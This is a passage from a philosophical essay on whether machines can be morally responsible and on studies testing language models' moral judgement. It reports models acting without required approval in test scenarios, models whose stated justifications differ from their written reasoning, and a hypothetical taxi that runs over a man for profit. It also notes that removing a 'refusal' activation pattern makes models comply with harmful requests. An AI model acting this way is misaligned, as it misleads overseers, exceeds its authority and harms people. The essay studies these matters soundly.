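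Even so, Dennett does not commit the fallacy that Müller describes, which is to take behaviour as proof of some further inner fact. Dennett denied that belief is such a fact. If he was wrong, he was wrong about what beliefs are, and the 2021 text contains no argument to show that. His discussion of the thermostat shows that he also considered mechanisms.

Block's machine is a more serious problem for Dennett. Anyone talking to it could predict its answers by treating it as an intelligent aunt, so by Dennett's standard it seems to have Aunt Bertha's beliefs. Dennett replied that no such machine could exist, because there are far too many conversations to store, and that anything that kept up a sensible conversation would have to work in some cleverer way. This is a good reply about actual machines, but a weaker defence of the claim that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable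 in this way, since the imaginary machine seems to lack something.

Müller could also accept Dennett's whole theory of belief and still keep his own conclusion about responsibility. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), Dennett treated having beliefs and goals as necessary for being a moral person, but not enough. A moral person must also be able to treat others as having beliefs and goals, to communicate with them in words, and to be conscious of itself in a way that lets it reflect on its own desires. A chess program has intentions in Dennett's sense, but it meets none of these further conditions.

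### Ethical behaviourism

John Danaher goes further than Dennett by drawing moral conclusions directly from behaviour. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2019), he argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that we agree has moral status, we ought to give the robot the same status. He calls this view *ethical behaviourism*. If a robot dog reacts to blows just as a real dog does, and we think those reactions show that the real dog can suffer, we should either treat the robot dog with the same consideration or find better evidence about the real one.

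Danaher claims that behaviour is enough to justify believing that a being is sentient, because we have no other access to sentience. He does not claim that suffering is nothing but behaviour, and he allows that sentience may be what ultimately gives a being moral status. Even the brain scans that reveal pain depend on behaviour, he points out, since scientists had to ask people what they were feeling to learn what the scans meant. He concludes that we should treat a zombie, which acts like a person but has no experiences, as we treat anyone else. When asked about a *confirmed* zombie, he replies that no evidence could confirm that it was one.

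To show that what a thing is made of does not matter, Danaher imagines doctors telling you that your spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based body. It would be cruel to stop caring about your spouse's feelings because of this. He also accepts that behaviour can be deceptive, but thinks we discover the deception by observing more behaviour. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running and jumping, you have reason to think he was faking.

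Smids objects that behaviour is not our only evidence. If a robot dog screams and shrinks away when kicked, it might do so because it feels pain, or because engineers designed it to simulate a dog in pain. The second explanation is much better, because we know that engineers designed it that way and nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain. The scream is about equally likely under either explanation, a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the engineers made sure that the dog would scream whether or not it felt pain.

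Danaher had argued in reply to a similar objection that origins should not matter, since a genetically engineered child would have the same moral status as any other. Smids agrees that a designed being could have moral status. The design matters to him only because it offers another explanation of the behaviour. In the alien spouse example, the discovery that the spouse is made of silicon gives no reason by itself to doubt twenty years of affection. Most people would find it far more disturbing to learn that a company had built the spouse to copy the behaviour of loving husbands from recordings so that customers would keep paying.

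Danaher can partly meet this objection because he counts anything observable as behaviour, including brain activity. If a robot's inner workings also count, we may look inside it for signs of a simulation. But this makes his view much less distinctive, and Müller could accept it, since Müller's complaint was that people ignore internal mechanisms. Smids adds that Danaher cannot stay neutral about which inner property matters. Danaher says a robot need not sweat or fidget to have moral status, but the only reason to ignore sweating and not screaming is that screaming is a sign of something important.

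Danaher's argument also concerns moral patients, and it does not carry over easily to responsibility. He points out that when we are unsure whether a being has moral status, many philosophers recommend assuming it does, because it is worse to mistreat a being that can suffer than to be kind to one that cannot. Smids notes that this has drawbacks, since someone might risk their life to save a robot that feels nothing. Holding machines responsible carries a different risk, because Véliz worries that the people who build them will escape blame. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, instead uses the problem of other minds to argue that moral agency should not require inner states.

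### Evidence beyond behaviour

If Smids is right, we should look at how a machine came to behave as it does. Controlling what it learnt from could make its words more informative. In 2017, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed keeping an AI system away from human discussions of consciousness and then asking it, for example, whether it could survive the loss of its body. If the system came up with ideas about inner experience by itself, imitation would be a much poorer explanation, and the likelihood ratio would be much higher. This would be hard to do with a language model, because people mention their feelings in nearly every kind of text. Removing the word "pain", for example, would still leave stories in which somebody burns a hand and jumps back.

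What a machine is made of could also matter. Smids describes experiments in which Kevin Warwick grew nerve cells from rat foetuses into a network and connected it to a robot so that it could switch on the robot's motors. Warwick has wondered whether a network as large as a human brain might be conscious. We know that brains made of such cells can support consciousness, but we do not know whether silicon chips can. Similarly, Jeff Sebo thinks we should be more confident that a lobster is sentient than that a robot lobster with the same functions is. Someone who had only ever seen birds fly would have had the same kind of reason to doubt that metal could fly, so this justifies starting with a lower probability that machines are conscious, but not ruling it out.

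A third source of evidence is how the machine's parts work together. Patrick Butlin and colleagues listed the features that are important in several scientific theories of consciousness, so that researchers can check AI systems for them. In one theory, a mental state becomes conscious when a central "workspace" makes its content available to many specialised parts of the brain at once. According to Freire and colleagues, Butlin's group concluded that current systems do not appear to be conscious but that engineers might build future ones with some of these features. The weakness of this method is that the theories conflict and rest on evidence from humans and other animals. A developer could also add a workspace to a program to improve its performance, and it would still be unclear whether that workspace was enough like the brain's.

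Researchers can also look for particular states inside a model and change them, as Lindsey did when he planted concepts in Claude's activations. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small GPT-like model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model received only lists of moves, yet the researchers found a pattern in its activations that corresponded to the positions of the pieces. When they altered this pattern, its predictions changed to fit the new positions.

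This intervention is important because a researcher may be able to read the state of the board from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Here, the pattern affected what the model did, so the model was not just repeating memorised sequences of moves. Correct predictions alone would not have ruled out that explanation. Similar work on larger models could test whether a risk to a person has any effect on the models' decisions.

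Doing the same for pain is much harder. Li's group knew what to look for, because the rules of Othello and the list of moves determine where every piece is. If researchers found a pattern that became active whenever a model wrote about being hurt, the pattern might be pain, or it might only represent the topic, as a novelist can think about a burn while describing it without feeling one. Changing the pattern would change what the model wrote in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what makes a brain state painful, and then whether anything in the model has the same feature.

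## What tests of moral judgement show about language models

Conversation is better evidence of what a machine understands than of what it feels, so typed tests may reveal something about its moral judgement. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*, which limits the conversation in Turing's test to morality.

They noticed that judges might identify a machine because it was morally better than a person, and that a conversation tests how well a machine talks about morality, which may differ from how well it acts. So they also considered a comparative version of the test, in which the judge reads what a person and a machine did and picks the one that acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the person, which could be a low standard if the person acted badly.

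### How people rate a model's moral advice

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran both kinds of test on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They asked 299 American adults to compare GPT-4's explanations of why an action was right or wrong with explanations written by people. When the participants did not know who had written what, they rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed. When asked which explanations came from a computer, they did better than chance. GPT-4 passed the comparative version but failed the original, possibly because its answers were noticeably good.

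Two other studies had similar results. In 2024, Basile Garcia's group found that people preferred models' moral judgements and were only modestly better than chance at recognising them (reported in Kasat, Singh and colleagues, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, 2026). In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

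These ratings measure how good an answer seems to its readers. If readers share a prejudice, they may give high marks to advice that reflects it. They may also reward a clear and considerate style, which models learn partly from people's ratings. Since models train on huge numbers of advice columns, a good answer to a new letter about a selfish brother-in-law may owe more to earlier letters about selfish relatives than to the details of the new one.

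### Performance and competence

Suppose a hospital asks a model which of two patients should receive a kidney. The model recommends Mr Osei and explains that he will die sooner without it. That answer is defensible, but if the model would have recommended whichever patient the question named first, Mr Osei's condition did not affect the recommendation.

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, published a paper in *Nature* that distinguishes *moral performance*, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that people who speak of models' "moral expertise" assume a capacity that researchers have no tests for.

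The obstacle is the *facsimile problem*, which is Haas's group's term for the difficulty of telling whether a model reasons about a moral question or imitates such reasoning. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that the problem arises because nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning in the answer.

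Haas's group proposes tests that a facsimile should fail. One kind uses cases that are unlikely to be in a model's training data and likely to elicit a familiar but wrong response. UAB Reporter mentions an example involving artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother. That could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son. A model that relied on resemblance to other texts might object to incest, although none occurs.

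A second kind of test presents the same case in different words and formats. In one example that the *Nature* paper cites, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Researchers can also change one detail at a time. A model's judgement of a man who lies to his wife should depend on whether he is hiding an affair or a surprise party, but not on whether he lies on a Monday or a Tuesday.

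These tests come close to measuring what Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity to reasons. They do not measure whether a model feels anything, so a model could pass them all and still fail Véliz's condition. They also do not determine which answers are right when cultures disagree. To address this, Haas's group suggests an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

Many existing tests of moral judgement measure something else. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between predicting what a population would judge and deriving a judgement from a moral theory and the relevant facts. A model could do either without the other. It might know that most people condemn a certain lie but be unable to explain why, or it might apply a strict theory correctly and reach a verdict that most people reject.

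### Moral facts in a crowded story

Most test cases are short and contain little except what matters morally. A typical one might read: "Dana's friend has stolen money from a charity. Should she report him?" In real life, Dana would more likely learn of the theft from a long message about a fundraising dinner, with complaints about the caterer and a remark that her friend will "put the cash back in March". She would first have to notice that the remark was important.

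In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and name any further information they needed. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Members of the public then compared pairs of responses, without seeing who or what had written them, and chose the better one for each task.

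The researchers turned these choices into a score β for each model, with ordinary people's responses at 0. The chance that a rater prefers the model's response to the human one is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

A β of 0 means raters would prefer the model's response to the human one 50% of the time. In the first experiment, which used 12 published cases and 590 raters, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so raters would prefer its response about 58% of the time. Three other models also beat the human responses on this task, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

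For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished stories that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details, and removed words such as "steal" that signal a moral problem. 586 people rated the responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the human responses before, now scored −0.35 for identifying relevant features, a preference rate of about 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14) also did significantly worse than people, while the other three models did about as well. Once the models had picked out some features, they were no worse than people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

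Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test cases make the task easier for the model. That is plausible, but the stories in the second experiment were both new and full of irrelevant detail, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that detail from the effect of not having seen the cases in training. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers used the best of several people's responses to each story.

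In the second experiment, raters did not prefer professional moral philosophers' responses to other people's on any task. Perhaps philosophers are no better at such cases, or perhaps the raters could not recognise better moral reasoning, in which case their preferences are weak evidence about the models.

### Lofty reasons and the choices they accompany

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by asking people whether a man should steal the only effective drug for his dying wife when the chemist is charging far more than he can pay. Kohlberg was less interested in people's answers than in their reasons, which he sorted into six stages. People at the lowest two stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those at the middle two to other people's expectations and to rules, and those at the highest two to general principles such as the value of life.

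Kasat and colleagues gave this dilemma and five others to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and several versions of Qwen3. They collected more than 600 responses and used other language models to assign each response to a stage. About 86% were in the two highest stages, compared with roughly 20% of human responses. Stage four accounted for half of the human responses but only 10% of the models'. Even the responses from Ministral 8B, a small model, mostly appealed to general principles.

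Most models' actions broadly matched their reasons, but some models' did not. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave arguments from the top two stages but chose actions that the researchers placed at stage three or four. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without what normally lies behind it.

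The evidence for this is weaker than the phrase suggests. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person at any stage may decide for or against stealing the drug. So it is unclear what makes an action "stage four", and therefore whether a model contradicts itself by pairing such an action with a stage-six reason. Each model also stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, which Kasat and colleagues treat as a sign of rigidity. But a person could appeal to human dignity both in the drug case and in a case about telling a patient the truth, and still be responding to the details of each.

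They also acknowledge that high scores might reflect only what training rewarded, because developers reward models for talking about rights and harm, and Kohlberg's highest stages describe much the same way of talking. A study that Kierans and colleagues describe does not use Kohlberg's stages. Models answered consistently within a questionnaire about abstract values and within another about concrete wrongs, but their answers to the two conflicted.

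### A more favourable reading

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that some of this pessimism comes from faulty tests. Lazar also worked on the experiments with crowded stories, so the dispute is partly within one research group. They re-examine MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Even strong models earned only about 60 to 75% of the available credit when they wrote free-form analyses of the dilemmas.

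Zhu and Lazar had models write a checklist for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. They then used another language model to judge how many of the philosophers' points each checklist contained, giving more weight to the more important points. The table gives results for five of the seven models on 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's checklist | Score for the model's free analysis |
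|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Models evidently know of many considerations that they leave out of their analyses, as a person might when answering a friend. In another comparison, points found only in the models' checklists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. However, many of the models' extra points were about giving a balanced or practical answer, and one can dispute whether those are moral considerations.

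The philosophers' checklists also had faults. Some criteria combined several demands, so an analysis that made the main point still failed. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria against MoReBench's instruction not to tie criteria to one line of argument. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some increase was expected, because more general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. In the table, Mistral 7B v0.1 covers more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model. Either small models are remarkably good at moral reasoning, or these measures mostly detect whether a model can list the topics that usually come up. Listing topics takes knowledge, but the hospital's model could list urgency, age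 and waiting time and still favour the patient whose name came first.

Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. They also point out that nobody gave people the free-analysis task, so no one knows whether 70% is a poor score. Their paper seriously weakens the claim that models fail because they do not know what matters morally. It does not refute Kilov and colleagues, because the important facts are already easy to see in MoReBench's tidy dilemmas. The strongest models in the paper, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are newer than those in the earlier experiments but were not given the crowded stories.

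### The same case in other words

If the model chooses Mr Osei because of his condition, rewording the question should not change its choice. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could change when only the option labels changed, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Zhu and Lazar cite work from 2026 in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

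*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models in three scenarios that required them to act. Four models came from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), four from Chinese companies (Qwen 3.6 Plus, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1) and one from a French company (Mistral Large 2512). In one scenario, a model monitoring an industrial site has to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without waiting for the required approval. In another, the model can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a bank's customer asks a direct question about data policy, but the bank prefers the model to send a link.

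The researchers wrote each scenario in five different wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times. They did not decide in advance which action was right. Instead, they measured four things:

- *Stability* is high if the wording makes little difference to how often the model acts.
- *Monotonicity* is high if the model's behaviour moves in one direction, or stays the same, as the stakes rise.
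- *Decisiveness* is high if the model does nearly the same thing every time. It is 0 for a model that acts in exactly half of the runs.
- *Pareto viability* is high if the model takes the better option once extra facts make everyone involved prefer it and everyone in authority permit it.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of these measures, so a model that completely fails on one scores 0.

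No model did well in every scenario. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and success in one scenario did not predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 in the leak scenario and 0.21 in the bank scenario. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often they acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, although the morally relevant facts were the same.

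The same model also showed some of the clearest sensitivity to a moral reason. Averaged over the five wordings, it recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, but in only 2% when it would have taken half of the customer's monthly pension. That drop is hard to explain unless the cost to the customer made a difference. In the bank scenario, though, the model kept disclosing details after learning that the bank's documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online.

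A high score is also weaker evidence of moral competence than it seems. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the leak, but according to Libert and colleagues, several models did well there by consistently doing what the site's engineer asked, however high the stakes, unless new facts settled the matter. A fixed-rule controller could do the same if its engineers supplied those facts as inputs, and Müller's braking rule is perfectly stable. Consistency may be necessary for moral competence, but a machine can be consistent without responding to moral reasons as such.

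### Can a model defend its answer?

When a doctor says that one patient should come first because she will benefit more, a colleague can ask how certain that benefit is and what the other patient will lose. Someone who has only memorised a good answer may not have a reply. Henselmans and colleagues tested for this by giving the same nine models 200 dilemmas without obvious answers. They classified the main type of argument in each response, then asked the standard critical questions for that type. Two of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged all the replies, including their own.

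The judges found a failure on at least one criterion in 18.2% of the defences they scored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its defences and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the rates for the other seven models ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%. Models rarely contradicted themselves or abandoned their positions. They more often lost marks for adding qualifications, which can be a sensible response to a good question. Claude and GPT-5.4 were both tested and used as judges, so the ranking may partly reflect which arguments those two models tend to rate highly.

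Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for this set of dilemmas, the results disconfirm the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, on which a model's arguments collapse under questioning. But their questions come from a textbook classification of arguments, and training text contains many replies to objections of this kind. A model that had learnt the usual replies along with the usual arguments could also do well, so the test is stronger evidence against shallow imitation than against thorough imitation.

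The researchers also compared the reasoning that models wrote before answering with the justification they then gave to the reader. For each model, the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. For example, a model might reason from values but justify its decision by the consequences. This could be misleading, though people also choose the argument their listener will find easiest to follow. The comparison was limited because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, and the researchers could obtain only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's.

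### Changing what the model represents

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone, however many questions they ask, whether the stated reason or something that usually accompanies it produced the decision. Changing the model's internal activations could help, as in the experiment on the board game Othello. For the hospital's model, researchers could collect pairs of cases that differ only in how ill a patient is, find the pattern of activations that changes with the illness, and then alter that pattern without changing the text. If the model then favoured the other patient, and altering the pattern for the order of the names did not have this effect, they would have good evidence that the model had chosen Mr Osei because of his condition.

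In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity controlled refusals in each of 13 open chat models. When they removed the pattern, the models complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Adding the harmfulness pattern made models treat a harmless request as harmful, whereas adding the refusal pattern tended to make them refuse while still treating the request as harmless. So a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model represented the request as harmful.

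Kasat and colleagues also mention a 2025 study in which Sebastian Schacht and Carsten Lanquillon disabled parts of models and found groups of artificial neurons specialised for different moral concerns. Henselmans and colleagues think such methods cannot yet confirm that a model's verdict is based on morally relevant considerations.

Even a complete success would leave open whether the model understands why people matter. The collision weight in a self-driving car's planner also helps cause what the car does, but it doesn't give the planner that understanding. A language model would be a better candidate for moral understanding if the same internal pattern also affected how it explained the decision and applied the same reasoning to unfamiliar cases, since these are the abilities in Hills's test.

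### People rationalise too

People fail many of these tests. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. With only the wording changed, to say that 400 people would die, 22% of another group chose the same programme.

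People also stick to moral verdicts after their reasons for them fail. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who had sex once, with contraception, and came to no harm. Many students condemned it, and still did after admitting that none of their objections applied. If giving arguments that don't explain a verdict proved that someone had only a facsimile of morality, that would be true of these students too.

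So inconsistency and rationalisation alone cannot show that models lack moral competence, but the amount and causes of the inconsistency still matter. Talk of deaths frightens people in a way that talk of survivors does not, but few people would probably change their minds about a dilemma because its options were relabelled "(A)" and "(B)". Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues in which models showed stronger versions of some human biases in moral decisions. A doctor who notices such a bias can correct it permanently, whereas a model usually starts its next conversation unchanged.

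Libert and colleagues did not give their scenarios to people. To do so, researchers would have to give each wording to a different group, as Tversky and Kahneman did, because a person who read both would remember the first. If nearly everyone in one group stopped the chemical leak and nearly everyone in another let it run, the model's 99-point change would no longer set it apart from people.

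## Accounts on which behaviour is enough for responsibility

A jury in a murder trial cannot see whether the defendant meant to kill, so it relies on what he did and said, such as buying poison the week before. This behaviour is only evidence of the intention that makes him a murderer. Danaher likewise treats a robot's behaviour as evidence of sentience. Other philosophers claim that responsibility, or something close to it, never required inner states. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether a machine's behaviour reveals choice or knowledge.

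The problem of other minds does not establish that behaviour is enough for responsibility. Tollon relies on that problem to conclude that a machine may one day be morally responsible for something no human is responsible for. But juries face the same problem, and they still consider intention when deciding whether a killing was murder. Defending the claim requires an argument about what responsibility is, not just about how hard it is to observe minds.

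### Accountable but not responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, then at Oxford, defend what they call "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it has three properties:

- It is *interactive*, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is *autonomous*, meaning that it can also change its state without a stimulus.
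- It is *adaptable*, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something has these properties depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. Around 1960, the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine out of some 300 matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and contained coloured beads for the possible moves. Michie chose the machine's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. He removed the beads it had played when it lost, and added more of the same colours when it won. Someone who saw only the moves would find a player that improved with experience, while someone who also saw the beads would find a fixed rule for adding and removing them. Floridi and Sanders, who cite Michie's work, can therefore call the machine adaptable at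 the first level but not at the second.

"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" defines morality by a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose a hospital's pump learns how much painkiller to give, and the threshold is 5 mg an hour. A pump that gives 4, 3 and 5 mg in successive hours counts as good, but if it gives 6 mg in the next hour, it counts as evil. A pump that gives nothing all night also counts as good, even if the patient is in agony, unless someone adds a threshold for pain. People have to decide what to measure and where to set the limit, and the pump need not understand either decision.

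Floridi and Sanders call such an agent accountable but not responsible, meaning that people can identify it as a source of good or harm, evaluate it and correct it, for example by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. This is useful when many programs interact and nobody foresaw the result, because engineers can find and stop the harmful program before anyone decides who is to blame. But "accountable" normally means having to answer to others, which the pump cannot do. People who modify or disconnect it are managing it, as in Strawson's objective attitude. Accountability in this sense therefore adds little to Moor's idea that we should hold a faulty robot causally responsible and repair it, apart from a moral standard for judging its effects.

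It also does little to refute Müller's claim that only responsible beings have obligations. Brey (2014) notes that the standard notion of a moral agent includes both responsibility for one's actions and accountability for their consequences. Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" for something that need not be responsible, but such an agent would be a counterexample to Müller's claim only if it had obligations. The 5 mg limit gives the hospital a duty to supply a safe pump, but it is much less clear that the limit gives the pump a duty.

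*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* raises a different objection, about the choice of level. A user may see a program that seems to act by itself, while its designer sees a table of instructions that the program cannot modify. The paper argues that, at the designer's level, the program is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible. Floridi and Sanders can reply that different descriptions suit different purposes. That is reasonable for classifying machines, but whether a designer deserves blame for a patient's death should not depend on the level at which we choose to describe the pump.

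### Praise and blame as a way of shaping conduct

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, makes the bolder claim that some robots could be morally responsible as well as accountable. She starts from Strawson's idea that a responsible agent is a fitting target of praise and blame, then asks what abilities those practices require.

In one of her examples, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match, and the friend finds out and resents him. The resentment gives the man a reason to apologise, and it hurts, which makes him more likely to turn up next time. It isn't what made breaking the promise wrong, since that would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. It also doesn't teach him that promises matter, since as an adult he presumably knew that. If he does turn up next time, his friend may never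 know whether he came because he promised or to avoid another quarrel. People also rarely ask someone who behaves well to explain why, so they reward people who help to impress bystanders along with everyone else who helps.

Gogoshin's argument, in outline, is this:

1. Morally responsible agents are those who have the abilities that our practices of praise and blame require and develop.
2. Those practices mainly respond to behaviour and change behaviour.
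3. So they require only the ability to behave reliably as moral norms demand.
4. A robot could have that ability.
5. So a robot could be morally responsible, and a member of the moral community if responsibility is what membership takes.

People learn to behave well partly because disapproval hurts. A robot could skip this learning because its designers could build the right behaviour into it. Gogoshin leaves others to determine whether engineers can program moral norms, though she is encouraged by how reliably some self-driving cars behave. She does not think such robots would have *moral autonomy*, the ability to act for moral reasons, but she thinks many people we hold responsible lack it too.

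Premise 2 is the weak point. If the friend learned that the man had left the bar in time but a car had knocked him off his bicycle, the friend would stop resenting him. The resentment was about why the man failed to come, not just about his absence. Gogoshin accepts that people look into motives after a wrong, but says that they do so mainly to decide on punishment and that people's explanations of their own actions are unreliable. But the friend stops resenting the man before any question of punishment arises. And if evidence about motives is unreliable, people will often blame the wrong person, but this doesn't show that motives are irrelevant to blame.

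Her standard also implies, oddly, that a man who has swindled pensioners for thirty years is not responsible, while a robot that has never swindled anyone is. This is because she holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the ability to keep them, although we treat these adults as responsible. We could say instead that the swindler can behave honestly but chooses not to. But to explain this unused ability, we would probably have to say that he can recognise reasons for honesty and act on them, which returns us to Fischer and Ravizza's account.

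Gogoshin accepts that we might see no point in blaming a robot, even one that had killed many people. She argues that it could still be responsible, because someone can be blameworthy even when actively blaming them would be inappropriate, a distinction she takes from the philosopher Angela Smith. This does not answer the further objection that blaming a robot would create a "blame vacuum", because the robot could not feel guilty or receive forgiveness. She concedes that this could cause serious problems if society has not agreed on what robots should do, but points out that people often get no apology or satisfaction from human wrongdoers, such as some who are struggling with addiction. She proposes institutions that would make amends on behalf of those who cannot, and thinks these could also cover robots. A robot might also learn from people's disapproval.

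These arrangements could help victims, but they do not require the robot to be responsible. If a lift traps a woman for six hours, its owner can compensate her and a mechanic can adjust the doors. A lift that adjusted its own doors after each complaint would work better, but hardly anyone would think it had taken responsibility.

### Holding a machine responsible

Hakli and Mäkelä write in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that it is not even easy to understand what holding a robot responsible would mean in practice. Daniel Tigard, a philosopher then at the Technical University of Munich, suggests in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) that it could mean several things. He draws on David Shoemaker's account, which divides responsibility into three kinds:

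- *Attributability* concerns what an action reveals about someone's character.
- *Answerability* concerns someone's judgement about reasons, which others can ask them to defend.
- *Accountability* concerns someone's regard for other people.

Shoemaker developed this account partly to explain why we hold some people responsible in one way but not in another. Tigard extends it to machines and, in Gogoshin's summary, a machine with one of the relevant features could be responsible in that respect. Suppose a bank's program refuses a customer a loan. She might demand an explanation from it, and the bank might use her complaint to train it to decide differently, without either of them having to think that the program felt sorry for her.

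The philosopher Marc Champagne replied in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* (2021) that holding someone responsible does not make them responsible. He imagines a tourist whom Chinese officials arrest as a spy and question about a secret briefcase. The tourist truthfully says that he knows nothing about it, which is also what a spy would say. After state television reports the case, over a billion people blame him. Their blame cannot make him guilty, because if it did, he would suddenly know where the briefcase was. Champagne argues that a robot likewise lacks the mental states that would make it blameworthy, however many people blame it and however convincing its answers are.

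Champagne's other main example is a woman who worked in Quebec hospitals for twenty years before officials discovered that she had no nursing degree. Even if she had done the job well, people wanted to know whether she was a real nurse. The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because although her colleagues' belief did not make her a nurse, the qualification she lacked exists only because people created an institution to grant it. Some facts therefore depend on social practices without depending on what everyone believes, and responsibility could be one of them.

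In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard replied that he had not meant to choose between the extreme views that responsibility is an objective property and that our responses create it. He thinks most people combine the two in some way. He also noticed that Champagne had written that someone whom a jury finds guilty "is (and thus was) guilty", which sounds as though the verdict creates the guilt. It does not, because innocent people whom juries convict remain innocent. Champagne probably did not mean that it does, since he had added the condition that the method of inquiry is sound.

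Tigard could give a better answer to the example of the tourist. Our practice of blaming people includes standards for blaming them correctly, such as that someone blamed for spying must have spied. By those standards, the billion people are mistaken. Tigard can therefore give our practices priority without claiming that all blame is correct. But he would then need to show that a machine meets the standards for at least one kind of blame. He says that AI is not close enough to us to be a candidate for the sorts of responsibility we ascribe to one another, so he disagrees with Müller less than the title of his first paper suggests.

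### A ruthless taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some machines meet the standard for attributability. They imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he sees a man lying in a lane too narrow to drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time. The passengers are busy talking and nobody else is about, so Travis drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that also aims only to maximise profit. In the same lane, it detects the man, infers that driving over him is the most efficient option, and does so. They argue that if Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to the man's life, Tesber is too.

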